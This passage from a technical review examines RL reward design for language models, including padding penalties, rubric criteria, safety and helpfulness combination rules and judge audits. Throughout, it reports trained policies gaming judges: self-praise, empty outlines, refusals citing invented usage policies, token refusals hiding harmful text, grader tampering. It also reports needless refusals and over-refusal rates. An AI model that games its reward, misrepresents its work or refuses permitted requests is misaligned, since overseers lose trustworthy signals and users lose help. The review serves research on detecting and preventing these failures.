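Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method with a tenth of the training steps. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained policy's biographies. Their first run left out the relevance term, and adding it made little difference. However, the reward stayed flat during training, so the policy may have written this filler from the start. Filler also wasn't unique to this reward. When they discounted irrelevant claims across several training methods, the share of correct claims fell by 4 to 15 points for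 every method that gave long answers.

### Combining the deduction with the main score

In the bleach example, the reply answers the question and includes the right warning, but raising λ to 1 would reduce its score to 0, the same as a harmful reply's. A developer can avoid this by capping the deduction or by multiplying the main score by a factor that never falls below, say, 0.5. A safe but padded reply would then score at least 0.5, while a harmful one would still score 0.

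*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides some evidence for multiplying the reward by a penalty instead of subtracting one. On programming tasks where a policy could tamper with its own grader, the multiplicative penalty worked better. It mainly affected tampering that had earned a high reward. The subtraction took the same amount whatever the reward, and a large one lowered accuracy on honest work. But a fixed deduction can work when detection is reliable. Khalifa and colleagues deducted a fixed amount whenever a policy passed the faulty check without solving the puzzle, and its real performance recovered. They could detect these cases because they knew which solutions were correct, but a judge of relevance has no answer key.

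The penalty can also change during training. *IR³* (2026) proposes a limit on reward hacking, with the penalty raised while the policy exceeds the limit and lowered once it no longer does. For padding, the limit could apply to the average number of unneeded tokens per reply.

### Criteria that forbid padding

A rubric can include the penalty as one or more criteria. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a judge that checked each reply against a rubric. In early experiments, the model began adding assurances that its reply met every requirement, and the judge accepted them. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, which require the reply to be clean, without odd artifacts such as very long self-evaluations, and complete, with no cut-off final sentence.

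The reward is 1 if the reply meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a reply that fails either of the new criteria gets 0. An average would be a much weaker deterrent. With seven ordinary criteria and these two, all weighted equally, a reply that praised itself would lose 1/9 but gain 2/9 if the praise misled the judge into passing it on two others.

On the *AdvancedIF* benchmark, the all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met. The benchmark also gives credit only when a reply meets every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward. This comparison didn't test the two anti-hacking criteria.

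He and colleagues write that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they report no rates. In their published example, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the criteria explains after each joke how it meets the request, then repeats and revises the whole set. The policy trained with them gives only five jokes. The criteria target self-evaluation, so a judge might not apply them to a disclaimer or refusal phrase, and a safety rubric would need to name those separately.

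Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, also use a rubric to defend against reward hacking. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later compared their released model with another policy built on the same base model. The two models differed in training data, rewards and settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defense rubric.

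Yang and colleagues point out that negative criteria have to be written, and suggest instead keeping the rubric as it is and ignoring a random part of it at each training step. The judge grades all replies to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. When they dropped about half the criteria, a stronger reference judge gave their largest policy a late-training score of 57.4% in science, up from 50.4% with the full rubric, and 30.1% in medicine, up from 28.2%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric.

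### Grading only the final answer

Another approach is to extract the part of the reply that should contain the answer and ignore the rest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example for a math problem whose answer is 117. A program reads the number from a marked box at the end and gives 1 point for 117 and 0.6 for 118, a known near miss. For any other number, a judge scores the steps. The reward drops by 0.5 if there is no box, and by 0.3 if the policy repeats itself without reaching the right answer. Repetition therefore doesn't change the reward for a correct reply.

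*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics. It uses fixed programs to check criteria where possible. For the other criteria, it shows the judge only the context each one requires, so the judge can't give credit for self-praise left out of that context.

In safety grading, however, the text that extraction ignores may contain the harm. A policy that must put its final answer in a marked field could write a phishing email before the field and a refusal inside it. A judge that reads only the field would pass the reply. This example is hypothetical, but Wen and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in video search, where a length cap hid excess length from the reward. Extraction is therefore better for grading correctness, while a safety judge should read everything the user will see.

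### Credit only for quoted text

A judge can also read the whole reply but give credit only for criteria it can support with a quotation. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure how much of a policy's score was undeserved.

Before rubric training on science questions, one policy learned to imitate complete answers that a stronger model had written while seeing the rubric. Another was prepared with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the policy writes its own replies and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. Both then trained with GRPO, and Qwen3-32B judged their replies.

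The policy trained to imitate answers learned to claim that it satisfied the rubric. When asked for a physics derivation, it described one without giving it and received full marks. The distilled policy wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648. By step 600, all eight of the imitation-trained policy's replies received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score couldn't be used to tell good replies from bad ones in those groups.

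A keyword search flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 3,082 of this policy's 4,096 replies. Qwen3-32B regraded the flagged replies with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote support for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without providing one. Unflagged replies kept their original scores.

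| Grading | Policy that imitated answers | Distilled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| After new instructions | 0.422 | not reported |
| After checking quotations | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The flagged replies lost about 0.57 points each. The new instructions accounted for 96% of the loss, and checking the quotations added little. The instructions already required quotations, though, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that requirement from the effect of the ban on crediting claims.

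The distilled policy's stable score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its replies and the judge therefore regraded very few. The low rate suggests that the policy rarely made the kind of claim the search looks for, but it doesn't show how often the stricter grading would remove credit from an honest reply.

The first policy may have picked up the habit from its training examples, because the stronger model was instructed to maximize the rubric score. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy instead learned to write outlines with instructions on what to explain and where to provide an example, but no actual explanations or examples. One of these outlines received 30 out of 30 points. A new rule flagged 42.6% of the replies by counting bullet points that began with instructions, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677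 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, so a judge has to read the flagged replies.

For their final comparisons, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade every reply under more detailed rules:

- The judge gives two verdicts on each criterion, an ordinary one and one that excludes credit for tricks.
- Each quotation must match a numbered line exactly, which a script checks. Properties of the whole reply, such as its organization, need no quotation.
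- Mentions of the grader, unsupported self-praise, unfinished plans, copied keywords and mechanical repetition earn no credit.
- Headings, summaries, completed derivations and ordinary mistakes don't count as tricks, and self-praise doesn't cancel real evidence elsewhere.
- The judge removes credit only in clear cases, and deductions under negative criteria always remain.

Wang and colleagues used these rules to evaluate policies, not to train them. A policy trained against such a grader might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote. In Fan and Yoon's experiment, judges still gave generic statements most of the original credit after the required content was gone, and a judge can quote such statements exactly.

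Requiring a quotation from the reply doesn't prevent credit for false statements, because they can be quoted as easily as true ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions where the evidence doesn't support a definite answer. In one example, a reply that gave a false probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest reply.

A token refusal followed by harmful text would cause the same problem in safety grading. If the criterion is whether the reply declines the request, the judge can quote the refusal sentence as evidence. To prevent this, the judge would also have to confirm that nothing else in the reply complies with the request.

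### Legal padding and missing caveats

Padding can also replace useful text without making a reply longer, and a length penalty can't detect that. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good reply and a worse one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to introduce one specific flaw, and law students reviewed the results under attorneys' supervision. The flawed replies averaged 1.01 times the length of the good ones.

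The table shows how often eight reward models preferred the good reply for four of the 13 kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | What the worse reply does | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalese padding | Restates the answer in heavier legal language | 78% | 61–87% |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the answer | 71% | 46–96% |
| Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 87% | 64–99% |
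| Hedge stripping | Removes appropriate caveats | 60% | 21–77% |

The models usually judged correctly when a reply gave disclaimers instead of an answer. They did much worse when the flaw was a missing caveat, and two of them chose the overconfident reply more than half the time. For these models, a penalty that discouraged caveats would make this problem worse.

The repair in *HARVE* resembles the removal of a verbosity direction described earlier, but covers several flaws at once. It finds a direction for each chosen flaw in much the same way, using training pairs in which the reward model preferred the worse reply. The method then edits the vector w that turns activations into a score:

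w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space spanned by these directions and α sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the model stays the same.

The models' preference for good replies rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the flaws the edit targeted, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the other flaws, performance rose for five models and fell slightly for three, although the paper's text describes an improvement for all eight.

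The evaluation also included safety comparisons from RM-Bench, a general test of reward models. Average accuracy rose by about 2 points on prompts the policy should refuse and 5 points on prompts it should answer. Accuracy on prompts it should answer fell for two of the eight models, so a developer would need to check each model for a new preference for over-refusal. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the edited reward models. Their method also requires access to a model's weights and a single numerical score, so it doesn't apply to most prompted judges.

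### When the relevance judge is wrong

None of these experiments trained a policy with an irrelevant-content penalty against a safety judge. In safety training, the penalty would add a second judge for the policy to exploit. The video-search policy exploited a relevance model by listing several things the user might want, which raised its score. A policy could similarly make a disclaimer look relevant, for example by mentioning bleach and bathroom tiles in a sentence that gives no useful advice. This risk is untested, but the outlines in *OPD Before RL* show that a judge can mistake on-topic text for an answer.

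The opposite mistake would be to penalize advice that the user needs. In the bleach example, a judge might mark the warning about other cleaners as off-topic because the user mentioned only bleach. A related dispute concerns SAFE, a fact-checking method that discards claims it considers irrelevant. According to Amatya and colleagues, the developers of a rival method object that this step also removes many claims worth checking.

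Even occasional mistakes of this kind could train the policy to omit the warning. If the judge wrongly penalizes the 25-token warning 20% of the time, the average penalty at λ = 0.1 is only 0.005. But as with a length penalty, nothing offsets it if the main judge gives no credit for the warning.

A negative criterion can protect a necessary warning by deducting points when it is missing. One HealthBench rubric, for a user with neck strain, deducts 5 points for not advising the user to seek help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. Meeting this kind of criterion requires more text, so a developer can't reduce padding simply by increasing every negative weight. Before training, it would also be worth testing the relevance judge on pairs of requests where the same warning is needed in one and padding in the other.

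## Rewards for refusing and for answering safely

Penalties for padding only adjust the main score, so they do little if that score rewards the wrong thing. Refusing is the easiest way to earn a score that measures only safety, while a well-written phishing email gets full marks if the score measures only helpfulness. Developers therefore often score both and combine them into one reward. The rule for combining them affects how much a policy gains from a disclaimer, a refusal phrase or a partial answer.

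### Rewarding only one goal

A safety-only reward raised the refusal rate of the Qwen Team's small model to 96.6%. The reward required the guard model to classify both the reasoning and the reply as safe. A refusal almost always passes that test, so the reward did not favor answering safely over refusing.

The refusal rate somewhat overstates the problem, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful and refusing many of those was appropriate. But if the rate covers the whole set, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

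The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes a hybrid reward, which adds a helpfulness score H from a separate reward model:

- min(−10, H) if the reasoning or the reply is unsafe
- min(−5, H) if the reply is a refusal
- H otherwise

The table compares the two rewards for the model when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| | Before training | Safety only | Hybrid |
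|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Safe replies, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| Win rate on a general benchmark | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |

With the hybrid reward, refusals became rarer than before training, even though most of the test prompts were harmful. The cap of −5 applies to every refusal, even of a harmful request, so the policy learned to say something harmless instead. How harmless those replies were is less clear, because WildGuard classified 1.9% of them as unsafe and Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. The higher figure may be more accurate, since WildGuard missed about a third of the harmful replies in Feng and colleagues' tests.

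In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained some policies only to obey a developer's standing instructions and others only to help the user. Neither goal was safety, so the experiment is only an analogy. On requests that conflicted with the instructions, rewarding compliance alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance score from 0.61 to 0.85 but lowered its helpfulness score from 0.35 to 0.21. Rewarding helpfulness alone raised helpfulness to 0.66 but lowered compliance to 0.50.

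A safety-only reward doesn't always have this effect. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training on a guard model's feedback alone made every model except the smallest more helpful on harmless prompts. The paper is about models whose output passes through a filter, and its reward may differ from the Qwen Team's.

### Adding or multiplying

Suppose one judge scores safety and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the policy writes three replies to the bank-password request. The first refuses and explains how customers can spot such emails. The second writes the email. The third outlines how such emails work but leaves out some details and hedges. The last row of the table shows the third reply after the policy adds disclaimers that raise its judged safety from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing its content.

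| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal with safe help | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hedged partial answer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| Hedged partial answer with disclaimers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

The clean refusal beats the harmful answer and the original hedged answer under both rules. The disclaimers make the hedged answer win under both.

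In this example, multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores is easier to exploit than adding them. The hedged answer beats the clean refusal once its judged safety passes 0.70 under the sum, but only 0.57 under the product. A reply with helpfulness h beats the refusal when its judged safety exceeds 1.4 − h under the sum, or 0.4/h under the product. The second threshold is lower for every h between 0.4 and 1, so a reply that is more helpful than the refusal but not perfectly helpful needs less padding to win under the product.

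Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores ensures that a safety score of zero gives a reward of zero, however heavily the developer weights helpfulness. If the developer instead adds the scores and counts helpfulness twice, the harmful answer earns 2.0 and the clean refusal only 1.8.

Neither rule works well if the helpfulness judge gives every refusal a zero. A bare refusal would then earn 1.0 under the sum and 0 under the product, the same as the harmful answer. The judge has to give some credit for refusing well.

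### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI's safe-completion method, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives this kind of credit. Earlier methods had also tried to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, combined signals for both. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed rule-based rewards, which break a safety policy into clauses and score a reply on each one. They resemble later rubrics, and a clause that requires an explanation could likewise reward a stock one.

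Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the new reward for reply i as

r<sub>i</sub> = h<sub>i</sub> · s<sub>i</sub>

Safety s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the reply fully follows the content policy, 0 if it severely or definitely violates it, and between 0 and 1 for borderline or minor violations. Helpfulness h<sub>i</sub> is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly through a well-reasoned refusal and relevant alternatives. The model can therefore earn a good reward on a request it shouldn't fulfill, but only by offering something useful.

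The method also changes what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing depended mainly on whether the user was seeking instructions, while the new one depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. In one example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The older model o3 answered in full when the request resembled a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications and referred the user to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals.

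Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues compared the whole training process with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each.

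In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety was similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The graded safety score may contribute, because it penalizes serious violations more than minor ones. Graded scores may also help in other ways. In runs by Lee and colleagues, harmful replies that the judge passed became more common when the reward was a yes-or-no verdict and usually less common when it was a probability.

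The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. Part of this gain is due to the scale. A plain refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and concrete alternatives score 3, so a model trained to give plain refusals could hardly score well. Human reviewers provide better evidence because they used neither this scale nor OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

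The training examples changed along with the reward, so these comparisons don't show that multiplying is better than adding. The product could encourage a new kind of padding. If all the replies to a malicious prompt are safe refusals, s<sub>i</sub> is 1 for each and only h<sub>i</sub> can separate them. Under a scale like the one in the evaluation, a stock paragraph of safety advice would raise a refusal's score from 1 to 2. The helpfulness judge must therefore distinguish advice that suits the request from advice the policy could attach to anything.

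The approach has since spread. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the refusal but steers the model's internal activity to make it more constructive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main safety metric and applies it to the actions of agents as well. Like the main metric for GPT-5.6, it doesn't count needless refusals, so OpenAI also plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests. Astra improves on GPT-5.6 on both. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

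### Gates, large weights and limits

Other recent rewards make safety a condition for earning anything else. In *SAVeR²* (2026), an unsafe reply earns 0, while a safe reply earns 0.5 and another 0.5 if it is also useful. A refusal can count as useful if it explains the reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. A separate reward addresses over-refusal. Because the reward has only these fixed levels, a disclaimer that makes the judge slightly more favorable without changing a verdict has no effect. But a disclaimer that changes the safety verdict from unsafe to safe can raise the reward from 0 to as much as 1.0.

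*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds its scores instead. It trains a model that can ask clarifying questions about an image and a request before answering:

R = w<sub>s</sub>R<sub>safe</sub> + w<sub>h</sub>R<sub>help</sub> − w<sub>o</sub>R<sub>over</sub> + w<sub>e</sub>R<sub>eff</sub>

R<sub>safe</sub> is 1 for a safe final answer, R<sub>help</sub> measures helpfulness, R<sub>over</sub> is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request, and R<sub>eff</sub> rewards asking fewer questions. On a harmful request, a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one if w<sub>s</sub> is larger than w<sub>h</sub> + w<sub>e</sub>, the most that the unsafe answer could gain from the other terms. Another reason to give the efficiency term a small weight is that, in an earlier attempt, a similar term discouraged the model from asking questions when it should have, much as a length penalty can discourage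 a needed warning.

GPT-4o-mini judges both safety and helpfulness in this reward. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, token refusals misled it more often than they misled any other judge. A large weight on safety magnifies such a mistake because the wrong verdict then outweighs everything else in the reward.

Chen and colleagues set a limit instead of fixed weights. Their policy maximizes helpfulness as long as its average compliance score stays at or above τ = 0.7. After each step, training updates the weight λ on compliance:

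λ<sub>new</sub> = max(0, λ − η(average compliance − τ))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while compliance is too low and falls once it exceeds the limit. On conflicting requests, Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.70 for compliance and 0.56 for helpfulness, so it kept most of the gain from helpfulness-only training without the loss of compliance.

A safety test gave another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, safety instructions and a set of jailbreaks. The method lowered the attack success rate from 30.6% to 22.6%, while over-refusal rose only from 7.6% to 8.6%. Ordinary supervised training on the same data raised over-refusal to 28.1%.

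The limit applies to the average, so individual replies can still fall below it. The average is also calculated from the judge's scores, so if padding raises it by 0.1, a policy with true compliance of 0.6 appears to meet the limit, and λ stops rising.

### Refusals that cite an invented policy

A policy can also earn credit for helpfulness by refusing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study of general quality. They asked whether judges that reason before scoring are better for training than judges that score immediately.

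OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the standard of correctness, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on about 164,000 of its verdicts. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then gave replies to ordinary user requests a score from 0 to 9, which was used to train policies. The grading prompt covered instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

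Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high scores from that judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. For policies trained with reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. A developer looking only at these scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues read 100 replies from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model consistently refused the request, cited an invented usage policy that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. One request was for an essay on habits that lead to success.

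This approach also worked on a different judge and benchmark. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with a baseline's, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of replies, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It relied more on inventing requirements that its own reply met and on praising itself.

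The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already included rules against manipulative replies, because Liu and colleagues had seen some in earlier tests. They rewrote it several times to target the new pattern, but it still failed. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set didn't predict the problem either. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, and a version that hadn't imitated the larger model's reasoning scored 85.1. Yet policies trained against the second version did badly when gpt-oss-120b graded them. Imitation may have given the small judge some of the larger model's blind spots, so that a policy that learned to fool one judge could fool both. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 made the same mistake.

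Neither adding the safety and helpfulness scores nor multiplying them would correct this. If the judge gives the invented refusal 1.0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, the refusal beats an honest essay with 1.0 and 0.8 under both rules. A separate penalty for refusing harmless requests looks more promising, because the response refuses openly and a simple refusal classifier might detect it. This is untested here, and the classifier would have to disregard the invented policy and the self-praise.

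The evidence comes from one starting model. Policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, perhaps because those models behaved differently before training.

### Rewards that favor template refusals

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Fixed rules computed the rewards for these questions, and a much larger model judged the results afterwards. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list.

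The table shows the points for refusing and answering under two of the rewards. The outcome-only reward consists mainly of these points. The answer-aware reward halves them and adds as many as 3 points for words the response shares with a reference answer.

| Request | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
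| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately made the outcome-only reward favor refusals. If the policy assigns probability p to a request being risky and 1 − p to it being harmless, refusing scores 6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3 points more than answering on average. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p exceeds one third. The reward also deducts 0.01 points per word. If an answer is 100 words longer than a refusal, this adds 1 point to the refusal's advantage and lowers the threshold to 22%.

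After the 2-billion-parameter policy was trained with the outcome-only reward on clearly harmless and clearly risky requests, the larger model classified 42.6% of the policy's replies as reward hacking. These included needless refusals, generic answers and short template refusals. With the answer-aware reward, the rate was 25.5%. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the rate was 18.3% with the outcome-only reward and 11.9% with the answer-aware reward. Ambiguous requests raised the rates, as expected from the points in the table, but they did so even with the answer-aware reward.

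Using a larger policy didn't make up for a bad reward. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the largest policy's replies were worse than before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% with the answer-aware reward.

The points for refusing and answering can't explain all of the improvement. If we ignore the word matching, refusing under the answer-aware reward is still the better choice once p exceeds about 36%, barely above the previous threshold. Most of the gain on the clear-cut requests therefore probably comes from comparing the content with a reference. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues rewarded replies for naming objects in the image, and the smallest policy's hacking rate rose slightly, to 27.7%. The policy could earn these points by mentioning objects without using them in its answer.

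A separate stress test gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, regardless of the request, and usually deducted points for anything else. The worst runs collapsed almost completely into that sentence. GRPO was the most consistent of three training algorithms, with hacking rates of 48% to 53%, while RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others, reached 67% to 68%. But because the refusal was the best possible reply under this reward and GRPO learned most slowly, its lower rate may mean only that it had not yet finished collapsing.

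Like other keyword matchers, the phrase list also checks only whether a phrase appears, so a reply to a risky request that opens with a listed phrase and then complies earns the 3 points. Changing the point values cannot fix this.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Developers can also use different rewards for harmful and harmless requests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless ones. Using separate rewards gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using a single preference score for all prompts. Including ambiguous but harmless prompts reduced refusals further.

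Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, built on this method by also scoring the model's reasoning. They argue that models often refuse ambiguous requests because they avoid thinking through what a harmful answer would involve. They therefore reward a model for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and for still giving a safe answer. For a harmful prompt with reasoning z and answer y, the two rewards are

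r<sub>h</sub>(z) = min(harm(z), 0.3)

r<sub>s</sub>(y) = 1 − harm(y)

where harm is the highest score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the text in any category. The cap of 0.3 limits how much harmful reasoning can earn. For harmless prompts, the reward averages a general reward model's score and a refusal judge's. The refusal judge's severity scale runs from 1 to 5, and a refusal that cites policy gets at least a 4, so this reward should discourage the invented policies that Liu and colleagues found.

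Kim and Kumar first added r<sub>h</sub> and r<sub>s</sub> and applied the total to every token. Answers soon became about as safe as they could get, so only changes in the reasoning could still raise the reward. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Next, they left out replies whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together and the policy was in effect learning only safety.

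The final version applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns. It computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the answers in each group of eight replies. Harmful reasoning then increased, but not uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

Each model, including the versions compared, was made by averaging the weights of four training runs. Its score is √((S² + C²)/2), where S is the share of attacks it resisted and C is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it didn't refuse.

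| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward for answer safety only, 1.5B | 0.892 |
| Both rewards added and applied to all tokens, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Earlier method, 7B | 0.909 |

The final model also gave safer answers when an attacker supplied the first few sentences of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety.

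The differences in the table are small, and averaging the runs hides how much they varied. The score is also a lenient measure of balance. A model that refused everything would have S = 1 and C = 0 and still score 0.71, whereas multiplying S by C would give it zero. C counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so a vague answer full of disclaimers could get full credit.

Separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer don't directly address padding, because a disclaimer in the answer still shares an advantage with the rest of the answer. A developer could extend the idea by applying a penalty for irrelevant text only to the tokens in that text, though Kim and Kumar didn't test this. Their method also teaches a model to write harmful reasoning, so a developer who shows the reasoning to users would need to check it for safety too.

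### Which errors a better rule can fix

Some of these failures come from the reward rule. Adding a helpfulness score or a penalty for over-refusal reduces the advantage of refusing everything. A harmful answer can't outscore a safe one through helpfulness alone if the reward multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, counts helpfulness only when the answer is safe, or gives safety a large enough weight. Scoring the parts of a reply separately can stop one part from earning credit for another.

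If the judge overrates a padded reply, a different reward rule can only change how large the mistake must be before it matters. The next table compares the clean refusal and the hedged partial answer again, with two rules added. One multiplies helpfulness by the cube of safety, and the other gives no reward unless safety is at least 0.9.

| Rule | Clean refusal | Hedged answer, safety 0.5 | Hedged answer, judged 0.8 | Judged safety needed to win |
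|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.50 | above 0.70 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.56 | above 0.57 |
| Helpfulness × safety cubed | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.36 | above 0.83 |
| Product, but 0 if safety is below 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The two stricter rules withstand the disclaimers in this example, but they also give little or no credit to replies with minor faults, so they distinguish less between mild and serious violations than OpenAI's graded score does. They don't help if padding moves the judge's verdict all the way from unsafe to safe, as a token refusal sometimes does.

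To find out whether the rule or the judge is causing the error, a developer can save the replies that won during training, have a reference judge rescore them, and apply the same rule to the new scores. If the wrong reply still wins, the rule needs to change; otherwise, the training judge's scores were wrong. In the disclaimer example, the error comes from the judge's scores, because correct ones would put the clean refusal first under both the sum and the product. In the example that counts helpfulness twice, the harmful answer wins even with correct scores, so the rule needs to change.

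This test works only if the reference judge doesn't make the same mistake. It would have failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high marks to refusals based on invented policies. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies themselves.

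## Checking and strengthening the judge during training

A reference judge can miss the same padded replies that the training judge misses, so a developer needs more than one kind of check. Lee and colleagues designed a series of checks for safety rewards and applied them mainly to Jev, the commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Their study is the most direct test so far of using a safety judge as a reward.

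### Four stages of checks

If Jev gives a reply a 4% probability of being harmful, its verdict is "safe" with 96% confidence. Many systems accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. A harmful reply that the cheap judge confidently passes, which Lee and colleagues call a confident miss, therefore never reaches the stronger judge.

The checks have four stages:

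1. Before training, the developer fixes the judge's question and the confidence threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which 95% of the confident verdicts are right on 100 human-labeled replies. For Jev it was 0.93, so a confident miss is a harmful reply to which Jev gives less than a 7% probability of harm.
2. The developer runs the judge on a larger set of human-labeled replies to see which way it errs, and adds sentences to harmful replies to see whether its verdicts change.
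3. The developer trains a policy on the judge's reward while two reference judges track the confident misses.
4. People read a sample of replies from the end of training.

Lee and colleagues set only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from their own results, so those criteria still need to be tested on a new judge.

Jev's confident mistakes on human-labeled replies were all missed harmful replies (the 30 of 267 mentioned earlier) rather than false alarms. A policy could gain from this kind of mistake.

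Padding seems to explain little of this blind spot. Appending an opinion, a claim of authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful replies changed at most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts and none of its confident ones. Jev's question includes an instruction to disregard what a reply claims about its own safety, which may have helped. But the test didn't include refusal phrases, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini and WildGuard in other experiments.

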